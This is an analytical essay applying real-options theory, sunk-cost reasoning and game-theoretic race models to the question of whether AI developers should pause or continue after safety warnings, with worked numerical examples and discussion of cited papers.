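In a simple example, a product costs 10 a unit to make. For each unit of yearly output, entering the market costs 20 and leaving costs 5, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If prices never changed, a firm would enter at any price above 12, which covers the running cost and the interest on the entry cost. It would leave at any price below 9.5, where its yearly loss exceeds the interest on the cost of leaving. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that when the price moves unpredictably, the entry threshold should be higher than 12 and the exit threshold lower than 9.5. At prices between the two thresholds, firms already in the market stay, but no new ones enter.

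Economists call the result hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. Pindyck gives the example of foreign companies that a strong dollar attracted to the United States and that kept selling there after the dollar weakened. In Dixit's calculations, the gap between the thresholds was wide even when sunk costs were small.

A two-year example shows why a firm might stay in a market while losing money. Suppose it will lose 3 this year. Next year it is equally likely to earn 10 or lose 10, and then the market closes. Next year is worth nothing on average, so the firm appears to face a certain loss of 3. But it can stay this year, find out how next year looks, and leave if the news is bad. Staying is therefore worth

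−3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2

If returning to the market would cost 12, the firm cannot profitably leave now and come back for a good year, so it should stay. A second firm that has never entered would also have to pay 12, so it should stay out. The two firms face the same prospects and behave differently only because the first has already paid to enter and would have to pay again to return.

If returning cost only 2, the answer would reverse. Leaving now and coming back in a good year would be worth 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4, so the firm should leave even though it expects to make money by staying. Weeds (1999) found a comparable reversal in a model of a research project with technological and economic uncertainty. The firm may abandon research quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit, which Weeds calls "reverse hysteresis". Developing a new AI model has more in common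 with research than with running an established factory. Real-options theory therefore doesn't always justify persisting, and whether a developer should persist depends heavily on what it would cost to come back.

### When the theory favours a pause

Suppose a developer receives a warning that has a 60 percent chance of being false. If it is false, continuing earns 40. If it is true, continuing causes a loss of 60. A test would show whether the warning is true but would delay the project at a cost of 5. The table compares continuing at once with testing first and continuing only if the warning proves false, both for society, which bears the whole loss, and for a firm that bears only 10 of the 60.

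| Choice | Value to everyone | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 20 |
| Test first | 0.6 × 40 − 5 = 19 | 0.6 × 40 − 5 = 19 |

For everyone together, the test turns a worthless gamble into a project worth 19. The firm still does better by skipping it, which gains the firm 1 and leaves everyone together 19 worse off. The firm makes no error of judgement in doing so. It would choose the test if it had to bear more than 12.5 of the possible loss, about a fifth, because the 40 percent chance of that loss would then outweigh the 5 that the delay costs.

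Real tests are less reliable than this one. Suppose the test detects only three-quarters of real dangers and never raises a false alarm. Then there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real and the developer goes ahead anyway, which adds an expected loss of 6. Testing is still worth 13 to everyone. Even a test that detected only a quarter of real dangers would be slightly better than continuing at once.

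The result is more sensitive to the cost of delay. A perfect test stops being worthwhile for society if the delay costs more than 24, and a developer may lose far more than 5 by pausing if a rival would take its market.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Environmental economists reached similar conclusions before real options theory existed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed whether to develop natural land when the development would be permanent. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

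Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in the first period, and by the start of the second will know what preserved land and developed land are each worth. Call these values P and D. Developing now commits the planner to D. Preserving now lets the planner choose whichever turns out to be larger, which has an average value of E[max(P, D)], where E means the expected value. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would choose today on the basis of averages and expect only max(E[P], E[D]). The difference is the quasi-option value of waiting:

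E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

It is never negative, because a planner who learns more can always keep to the original plan.

In the uncertain-warning example, stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth 40 with probability 0.6 or −60 with probability 0.4. Choosing after learning the truth is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 on average, while choosing in advance is worth 0 on average whether the developer stops or continues. The quasi-option value is the difference, 24, and subtracting 5 for the delay gives the 19 in the table. Fisher shows that quasi-option value is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment in Dixit and Pindyck's theory.

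Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. A developer that stops work and runs no tests may learn nothing by waiting, unless somebody else is investigating the same danger. If the only way to find out whether a system is dangerous is to build it, some development is valuable for the information it provides. That would be a reason to build a small version under close control, but not to release it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back from irreversible steps applies more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

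The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, notes that both the costs of a project and the benefits it puts at risk can be impossible to recover, and mentions investment in fishing fleets as an example of such costs. Both kinds of irreversibility make waiting valuable. Irreversible spending is a reason to wait only before the firm spends the money, but the possibility of irreversible harm remains a reason to wait right up to the step that might cause it, however much the firm has spent by then. A developer that has just finished training a model can no longer avoid the cost of training, but may still be able to prevent the harm by not releasing the model.

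*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* observes that existing real-options models of technology races assume a firm can lose only the money it invested, whereas an AI catastrophe could cause far greater losses.

Stopping can also be hard to reverse if the team scatters or the firm loses its place in the market. A pause that keeps the team together leaves the firm able to resume or to prevent the harm. Even if keeping the team idle added 6 to the cost of the test, pausing would still be worth 13 to everyone, compared with nothing for continuing at once.

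### When an option becomes an excuse

Almost any unfinished project might lead to something valuable, so a manager can defend another month's work on it as keeping an option open. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that this makes real-options reasoning unreliable for open-ended projects. The holder of a financial option can see its market price but not influence it, and must decide by a fixed date. A firm developing a new technology changes the project's value through its own work, has no market price to consult and often has no deadline. When the technology misses a target, the firm learns only that this approach failed with this budget in this time. More money or different customers might still make it succeed. They call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Warnings about danger raise the same difficulty, since a test can show that a system is unsafe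 as it stands but not that further work could never make it safe.

They also distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with many projects can drop one with little loss, but the managers running that project may damage their careers by ending it and may know less about what else the firm could do with the money. Managers at one high-technology firm described a "death row" of projects that the company had formally recognised should be ended but that kept surviving.

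If managers will not use an exit, it should not count towards a project's value. In the two-year example, staying in the market was worth 2 only because the firm would leave if the news was bad. If its managers would stay regardless, the firm would lose 3 on average. Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing milestones, deadlines and target markets when a project begins. They accept the drawback that a project that fails at its original purpose may reveal a better one. They also expect firms that actually use real options to abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms do. An outsider can test a company against this by asking how many projects it has ended after saying that it was only keeping its options open.

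Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?*, replies that options without fixed limits lead to escalation mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms. He also argues that when returns are volatile, a firm needs to be flexible about when it uses an option. High-technology managers told Adner and Levinthal that they found it hard to shut projects down, which casts some doubt on the first claim and on the reassurance it would offer about commercial AI developers.

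In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that the demand for rigid exit criteria ignores learning. A firm sets its criteria using what it knows at the start, and what it learns later may give it good reason to change them. They add that abandonment is only one source of flexibility, since a firm can also change a project's scale or design it for other uses. Adner and Levinthal reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics treat abandonment as a simple problem of implementation and overlook what a firm gives up to make abandonment work.

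The two positions are compatible if the firm changes its criteria before it sees the results. A developer that cites option value as its reason for continuing after a warning should be able to name the test it is waiting for, the date of the result and the finding that would make it stop. It may have good reason to revise these as it learns. But if it relaxes its condition for stopping only after the system has failed the test, its claim that it was preserving an option loses most of its credibility.

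Managers may set an exit condition sincerely and still have reason to break it later, because the remaining costs fall as the project proceeds. Suppose a firm approves a project costing 100 on the understanding that it will stop after spending 60 if expected earnings have dropped to 50. At that point, finishing costs only 40 more and nets 10, while the alternative is worth 5, so the firm does better by breaking its own rule. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes this as "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs", in which the logic of the original decision no longer matches the choice the firm later faces.

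### How managers use options in practice

For a study of troubled information-technology projects published in 2006, Amrit Tiwana, Mark Keil and Robert Fichman collected experimental data from managers in 123 firms. They found that managers were more likely to continue a project with negative feedback if it contained real options. According to *Getting real about biz options* (2007), an announcement from Tiwana's own university, Iowa State, the study presented this as a rational response by some managers and not simply as a failure to abandon the project.

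The study is good evidence that managers notice options and take them into account, but weaker evidence that their decisions were right. A manager who continues because of an option may still be making a mistake, since an option worth 2 does not justify a further loss of 10.

Guha (2009), in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment*, found that managers were more likely to make poor decisions about put options, which give the right to sell, than about call options. Guha attributed this to a feeling of ownership over what they would be giving up. Abandoning a project resembles using a put option, so managers may misjudge exits more often than expansions. A master's thesis by Poerink offers weak evidence that a formal method helps. Students who valued a project with real-options analysis were less prone to escalate than those who used the standard net present value method, which compares a project's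 expected returns with its costs in today's money.

A follow-up to the 2006 study supports the suspicion that managers use options as excuses. For *The Bounded Rationality Bias in Managerial Valuation of Real Options* (2007), Tiwana, Keil and two colleagues studied managers at 88 large firms. They measured six types of option: to grow a project, carry it out in stages, change its scale, switch its use, defer it or abandon it. Managers gave these options value only when the project's easily measured benefits were low. Tiwana said that managers who saw evidence of a coming loss began to recognise options they would otherwise have ignored.

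If a project's measurable returns already justify it, a manager loses little by overlooking an option to expand, because that option would not change the decision. This could explain part of the pattern, but the managers also overlooked the options to defer and abandon, which could have changed the decision. On this evidence, managers are least likely to consider waiting when a project is already lucrative, and a developer warned that its profitable model may harm other people is in that position.

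## How competitors make continuing rational

A pause is less attractive if a rival may take the market before it ends. In the example of the uncertain warning, testing first was worth 24, minus 5 for the delay, to a developer that bore the whole loss, while continuing at once was worth nothing. Now suppose a rival takes the whole prize during the pause with probability r. The pause is then worth

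24(1 − r) − 5

and beats continuing only while r is below 19/24, or about 0.79. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of getting there each month, the developer can pause for 14 months before r passes that level, provided the delay still costs only 5 in total.

A developer that bears only part of the possible loss has less reason to wait. With no risk of losing the market, it must bear 12.5 of that loss before the test is worthwhile. If the chance of losing the market is r, the threshold rises to 12.5 + 60r, so a 20 percent chance raises it to 24.5. It may matter little to everyone else which company wins, provided the rival's product is as good and as safe.

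These calculations assume that a developer that loses the race loses only the prize. If the rival's system had the same fault, and its failure would hurt the developer just as badly, pausing would offer less protection. The developer would have a probability r of winning nothing while still facing a 40 percent chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 24. The pause would be worth 24(1 − r) − 24r − 5, or 19 − 48r, which is positive only while r is below about 0.40. The longest worthwhile pause falls from 14 months to four.

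### A catastrophe that falls on everyone

The finance researcher David Tan built a model around this kind of shared danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is safe with probability p, in which case it is worth V and the follower gets a share S of that value. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The leader also pays I, the remaining cost of deployment. The expected payoffs are:

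Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

Both players face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. As long as the follower's share is below one half, a player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

However large D is, it has no effect on this trigger. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile at all. The leader expects to gain from deploying, compared with a world in which nobody deploys, only if V exceeds

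V_S = (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)

Suppose deploying a system costs 10 (I), the winner takes the whole prize, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each developer loses 100 (D). Leading is then better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5 (V_P), but it is better than neither developer deploying only if the prize is worth more than 37.5 (V_S). If the prize is worth 25, the leader expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −20. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

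A worse catastrophe widens this region. Doubling D to 200 raises V_S to 62.5 and leaves V_P at 12.5, so the gap between them, V_S − V_P, grows from 25 to 50. The paper writes the difference the other way round, as V_P − V_S, which shrinks as D rises. Its condition for the region to exist is also mistaken, because it depends on V, which appears in neither threshold. Setting V_P below V_S gives instead

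D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

If the winner takes everything, any shared catastrophe creates the region, but if the follower keeps a quarter of the value, D must exceed 25 in the example. These slips do not affect the cancellation.

In the model, past spending can also speed up deployment without any bias, because the term I includes only what the developer has yet to pay. In the table, I falls as the work proceeds while the other figures stay the same. The last column is the sum of the two players' payoffs, so it counts the catastrophe twice.

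| Cost still to be paid | Leading beats following if V exceeds | Leader gains from deploying if V exceeds | The two players gain together if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 56.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

A developer that has already paid all its costs would rather deploy than follow, however small the prize. To an observer this looks like sunk-cost bias, because the company that has spent the most is the quickest to deploy. The last column still understates the harm to society if people other than the two players would also suffer.

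Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows what AI could do, would not by itself slow the race. It would raise the players' estimates of D, which cancels out of the trigger. A warning may also lower p, the chance that the system is safe, which does affect the trigger. If p falls from 80 to 50 percent, V_P rises from 12.5 to 20, because the leader is less likely to collect the prize. But V_S rises further, from 37.5 to 120, so the warning widens the range in which deployment is a mutual loss. A developer with no remaining costs would not respond at all, because its trigger is zero whatever the value of p.

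### When the rival might also wait

The catastrophe cancels out of the calculation only if somebody is certain to deploy. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back survives, so waiting has a payoff of about zero. The prize that would justify a first strike then rises with D, as deterrence theory predicts. If the winner takes everything, that prize has the same formula as V_S. The two situations differ only in what a player expects to happen if it waits.

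Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Tan's paper does not cover them, but a simple extension does. Suppose that if the developer waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. If the winner takes everything, waiting is worth −q(1 − p)D, and continuing is better only if

pV − I > (1 − q)(1 − p)D

The catastrophe now counts in the developer's decision, with a weight of 1 − q. Suppose the prize is worth 30, there are no remaining costs, the chance of safety is 80 percent and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200. Continuing is worth 24 − 40 = −16 and waiting is worth −40q, so continuing is better only if q exceeds 0.4. If the loss would be 1,000, q must exceed 0.88. A larger possible loss therefore gives a developer more reason to wait, unless it is almost sure that its rival will go ahead.

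Extra competitors make this restraint harder to sustain. If each rival has an independent 20 percent chance of deploying, q is 0.36 with two rivals and 0.49 with three. The developer would wait with two rivals but continue with three, even though each of the three would probably have waited.

The extension also suggests a way to distinguish sunk-cost bias from preemption, which means acting early because a rival would otherwise take the prize. If every rival dropped out, q would fall to zero and a forward-looking developer in this example would stop, because continuing would be worth −16 and waiting would be worth 0. A developer attached to its past spending would remain just as attached to it. A developer's behaviour after a competitor withdraws is therefore better evidence of its motive than its behaviour while the race is close.

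### Developers that think they are safer

So far both players' systems have been equally safe. A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. In a winner-takes-all race that the rival is sure to finish, leading is better than following by

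p_self × V − I + D(p_self − p_rival)

where p_self and p_rival are the chances that each developer's system is safe. The last term is the premium. If the remaining cost is 10, the catastrophe is 100 and the chances are 0.8 and 0.7, the premium is also 10. It covers the whole cost, so the developer would deploy first even for no prize. If the catastrophe is 200, the premium is 20 and the developer would accept a loss to get there first. Those who fear catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to race.

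If a developer is right that its system is safer than its rival's, deploying first benefits everyone, because the world ends up with the safer system. But both competitors may sincerely believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. The one that most overrates its own safety has the lowest threshold for deploying, so it is the most likely to deploy first.

The argument also depends on the probability, q, that the rival will go ahead. Continuing lowers the risk of catastrophe only if q exceeds the developer's own risk divided by its rival's, here 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the rival is equally likely to hold back or go ahead, the developer cannot justify continuing by how bad a catastrophe would be, even if its system is safer.

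A warning about one developer's own system can turn the premium negative. Suppose tests lower the estimated chance that its system is safe to 0.6, while the rival's stays at 0.8. With D at 100 and a remaining cost of 10, the developer should let its rival lead unless the prize exceeds (10 + 20)/0.6 = 50. Even with no remaining cost, the prize must exceed about 33. A company therefore has a selfish reason to stop when evidence shows that its own model is faulty, but may not have one when the evidence shows that all such models are dangerous.

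### Cutting precautions to get ahead

Developers can also race by testing less. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model of this choice. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of precaution. A parameter called enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

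The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in a race where skill varies between 0 and 1.5 and every team makes its best reply to the others.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |

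In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about skill levels. A team that learns it is unskilled cuts precautions to catch up. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 sets its precautions at 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

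Tan reaches a more mixed conclusion about information. If reliable monitoring showed a leader that its rival was years from deploying, the leader would not need to hurry. Near the end of the race, however, a lagging player could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

The risks in the table are high partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than seeing a fully hostile rival succeed. A team that thought human extinction far worse than coming second would take more care than these figures suggest.

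### When both sides would rather hold back

Axios described the position of the AI labs as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when that description is correct. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and the first to do so receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

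A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace gains from accelerating only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which raises its expected prize by 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 16 and when it is above.

| Shared cost | Country's own choice | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
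|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 14 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At 30, a country does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the first-mover advantage. Strictly, the cost need only exceed what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, which is 16 in the example, rather than the full difference between winning and losing, which is 80.

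The last column of the table shows the same cancellation as Tan's result, although this result seems to contradict his. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 16 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30, because the country bears that cost either way. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before a race begins and he assumes that it is already under way. If a country is unsure which situation it is in, the better choice again depends on the chance that its rival accelerates. At a shared cost of 30, accelerating is better only if that chance is above 1 − 16/30, or about 47 percent.

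Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as mutual restraint earns more in each round than mutual acceleration. The threat becomes less effective as the expected arrival gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country for accelerating.

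Other writers also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the most dangerous races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", in which both sides prefer restraint but fear that the other will not keep to it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10 percent, or 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that the people in charge might value winning more highly than these ratios imply, for instance because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. Racing could then be rational for a company's leader at a level of risk that its employees and the public would refuse.

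Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state might rationally pause while its rival races. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In their model, when two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

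That last range depends on an unusual definition of a pause. In their model, a pausing state puts safety first but still has about an 18 percent chance of winning against an equally capable state that races. Pausing therefore makes the winning system more likely to be safe. If a pause meant giving up any chance of winning, the catastrophe would cancel out, as it does for Tan, and no level of danger would justify pausing against a rival that was certain to race.

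The formulas also show that a leading state may be willing to pause when its rival is not. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy would pause once the catastrophe was about as bad as winning is good, even if its rival kept racing. Even if the leader paused, the trailing state would keep racing unless the catastrophe was 3.7 times as bad.

### Races that talk can start

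All these calculations depend on what a developer believes about its rivals, and some people benefit from making those rivals look more threatening than they are. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to neglect safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI firms use the supposed race with China to resist regulation.

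Such talk can also create the race it describes. In the earlier example, continuing is the better choice only if the rival's chance of deploying exceeds 0.4. If each developer puts that chance at 0.3, both wait and neither loses anything. If alarming speeches raise their estimates to 0.5, both rush to deploy. The first to deploy expects −16 and the other −40. Each will then think it was right about its rival, although both were reacting to the same speeches.

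Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that countries were not yet racing to build AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, skilled people still moved between countries and leading labs, and developers published the weights, or internal settings, of many advanced models. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed that it was racing. Evidence from 2025 dates quickly in this field, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still finds less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race exists becomes widespread.

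Even if governments are not racing each other, companies may not be free to slow down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the objection that the contest between the United States and China began largely as a fiction, while the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. The employees who signed the July 2026 petition also pointed to "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. A company could exaggerate the threat from China and still be right that another American lab would take its customers. That claim is easier to check if the company names the rival and says how soon it could deploy a comparable system.

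Whether continuing is rational also depends on whether a pause would influence the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no competitor is certain to race, and that one is substantially less likely to do so if the other side holds back. Their case depends on the second claim. In one of their tables, a country gets 3 if neither side races or if it races alone. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. So unless restraint changes what the rival does, racing is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance the rival will race. On these figures, holding back is better only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. They intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, so the exact fraction means little. But a developer that says a pause would be pointless is making a claim about how its rivals would respond, possibly without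 having asked them.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that rivalry is the main motive. It notes that people at AI companies now say China will build superintelligence if they do not, but that they did not give this reason when OpenAI began. If they really feared both building it and letting China build it, the essay argues, they would at least raise the possibility of a treaty. The timing is better evidence of why the founders started than of why their companies continue, since a company can enter a field for one reason and stay for another. The essay's own explanations include optimism, familiarity with extreme risks and a failure to take the danger seriously emotionally, none of which requires attachment to past spending.

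The essay allows that competition explains part of the behaviour, especially for individual employees. A researcher at OpenAI may believe that the company would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. Resigning would then barely change the danger, and they would lose a large salary and a place on what might be the winning team. One employee among thousands is usually right to believe that the work will continue without them. That belief is less convincing from the head of a leading lab, whose decision to pause could change what competitors do.

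## When past spending carries information or protects a reputation

Under the forward-looking rule, only future benefits and costs matter, but past spending can be evidence about both. It can also affect what other people think of whoever stops the project.

Besides information and reputation, McAfee and colleagues mention limits on money and time, which work in the same way. If a team must deliver a product within 24 months and learns after six months that a better design would take 15, it can still switch. If it learns this after a year, only 12 months remain, so it has to finish the original design. The year already spent matters only because it leaves too little time to switch.

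A company's reputation can also be worth protecting. A firm building a diagnostic system with a hospital might expect to lose 3 by completing it. If the firm abandoned the project, other hospitals would be less willing to sign contracts, which would cost it 5. Completing the system is therefore better by 2. The lost contracts are a future cost of stopping, so the forward-looking rule already includes them.

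### Spending as evidence of what remains

In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) summarise McAfee and colleagues' argument that a large investment's failure to complete a project can be a sign that the remaining cost is low. The argument depends on an assumption about the hazard rate, which here means the chance that the next payment will finish the project, given that the earlier ones did not.

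For example, suppose a project needs between one and ten payments of $10 million, with each number equally likely. At the start, the expected cost is $55 million. A warning then cuts the value of the finished project to $40 million. If the firm has made one payment and the project is unfinished, it should expect to pay another $50 million, so it should stop. If it has made five, it should expect to pay only $30 million more, so it should finish. The past payments matter because they are the firm's only evidence of how much work is left.

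The same history is a reason to stop under a different assumption. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the project is impossible. If it is possible, each payment has a 50 percent chance of completing it. Every failure makes it more likely that the project is impossible, so the chance that the next payment will succeed falls from 1/4 at the start to 1/6 after one failure and 1/10 after two. If success is worth $80 million, a $10 million payment is worthwhile only while that chance exceeds 1/8, so the firm should give up after two failures.

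Oil exploration seems closer to the second case. In a 1990 survey of petroleum geologists that Baliga and Ely cite, the more dry wells a company had drilled, the less willing the geologists were to continue. An AI developer that has tried several times to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model may not know whether it is close to a solution or using a method that will never work.

### Investors who forget why they began

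Baliga and Ely propose another way past spending can be informative. People often remember what they paid for something but forget why they thought it worthwhile. For instance, a property developer keeps the invoices for a half-built apartment block but may forget details of the forecast that justified starting it.

In their model, an investor first learns a project's expected value, X, and the cost of starting it, c₁. If the investor starts, they later learn the cost of completing it, c₂. With a perfect memory, they should complete the project whenever c₂ is no greater than X, whatever they paid to start. An investor who has forgotten X but remembers c₁ should complete it if

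c₂ ≤ E(X | the investor chose to start at cost c₁)

The right-hand side is the average value of the projects the investor would have been willing to start at that price. The investor would have started only the most promising projects at a high cost, so a high starting cost suggests that this one looked good.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 7 or 12, starting it costs either 1 or 6, and completing it costs either 1 or 10. A project worth 7 is never worth starting for 6, because even the lowest completion cost would leave no profit. An investor who remembers paying 6 but has forgotten the project's value can infer that it is worth 12, and should complete it for 10. At a starting cost of 1, both kinds of project are worth starting, so an investor who remembers paying 1 knows only that the average value is 9.5, and should not pay 10 to complete it. Baliga and Ely call this greater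 willingness to complete projects that cost more to start the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even when it was clear that it would lose money.

Organisations also lose information, especially when managers leave. A new chief executive may treat a predecessor's spending as evidence that the project was promising. Baliga and Ely give the example of Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and continued the restructuring that his predecessor, John Akers, had begun. They interpret this as Gerstner relying on information in the plan that IBM had otherwise lost. But Gerstner said he wanted to see the existing system fully in place before trying alternatives, which could equally mean that he was waiting to see whether it worked.

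High past spending can also be a bad sign. If the first oil well was expensive to drill, extracting the oil may be expensive too. An investor who has forgotten the forecast should then be less willing to continue after a costly start. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect. In one of their numerical examples, it outweighs the Concorde effect for projects that were cheap to start, and the reverse is true for expensive ones.

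An outsider who can see what a company spent but not what it expected to earn is in much the same position as the forgetful investor. Baliga and Ely point out that even investors with perfect memories would appear to such an outsider to show a Concorde effect, for the same reason as in Guenzel's shopping example.

### An experiment on memory

To test the theory, Baliga and Ely recruited 100 business students and used the values and costs in the example above. The students first decided whether to start each of 20 projects, then went back and decided which ones to complete. At the second stage, the screen showed the starting cost and two possible values, without indicating which was correct. Sometimes both values were 12, so the students had nothing to remember. About one student in five was paid according to their results, receiving between $78 and $119.

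The table shows how often they completed a project when doing so cost 10.

| What the student knew | Had paid 1 to start | Had paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| The project was worth 12 | 118 of 131 (90 percent) | 46 of 80 (58 percent) |
| The project was worth 7 or 12 | 71 of 210 (34 percent) | 40 of 94 (43 percent) |

In the first row, everyone should have completed the project, because paying 10 brought in 12. Many who had paid 6 gave up, perhaps because they added the 6 to the 10 and concluded that the project cost more than it was worth. This is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect. The investment experiment by Negrini and colleagues, which also used real money, found the same reversal. This result also conflicts with the memory theory, which predicts that past spending will have no effect on people who know what the project is worth. Baliga and Ely suggest that the students were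 applying a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a large bill often means that a project is over budget.

When the students had to rely on memory, the pattern reversed, as the theory predicts, but the difference of 9 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Baliga and Ely get a much larger estimate, 41 points, by measuring the change from the first row, where the gap was about 33 points in the opposite direction. This assumes that the tendency to give up on expensive projects was just as strong when the students were unsure of the value. Among students who had always completed the project when they knew it was worth 12, the completion rates were 32 and 50 percent, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

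The experiment provides some evidence that forgetting makes people more likely to continue after a costly start. It does not show that they reason as the model describes. Someone reasoning that way would always have completed the project after paying 6, but fewer than half of the students did.

### When the inference fails

Past spending shows what a project's founders believed when they committed the money. In the example, a successor who sees that the founders paid 6 can infer that they valued the project at 12. If a warning contains evidence the founders did not have, and that evidence lowers the project's value by 3, the project is worth only 9 and the successor should not pay 10 to complete it. If the founders already knew about the problem and started anyway, their estimate of 12 includes it, and the successor should not subtract it again.

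The successor also has to trust the founders' judgement. Suppose there is a probability h that they were careless and would have started any project at any price. Given that they paid 6, the expected value of the project is

7 + 5/(1 + h)

This is 12 if they were definitely careful and 9.5 if they were definitely careless. Completing the project for 10 is worthwhile only if h is below two-thirds. In an investment boom, when many companies spend heavily because their rivals do, heavy spending is weaker evidence of a careful forecast.

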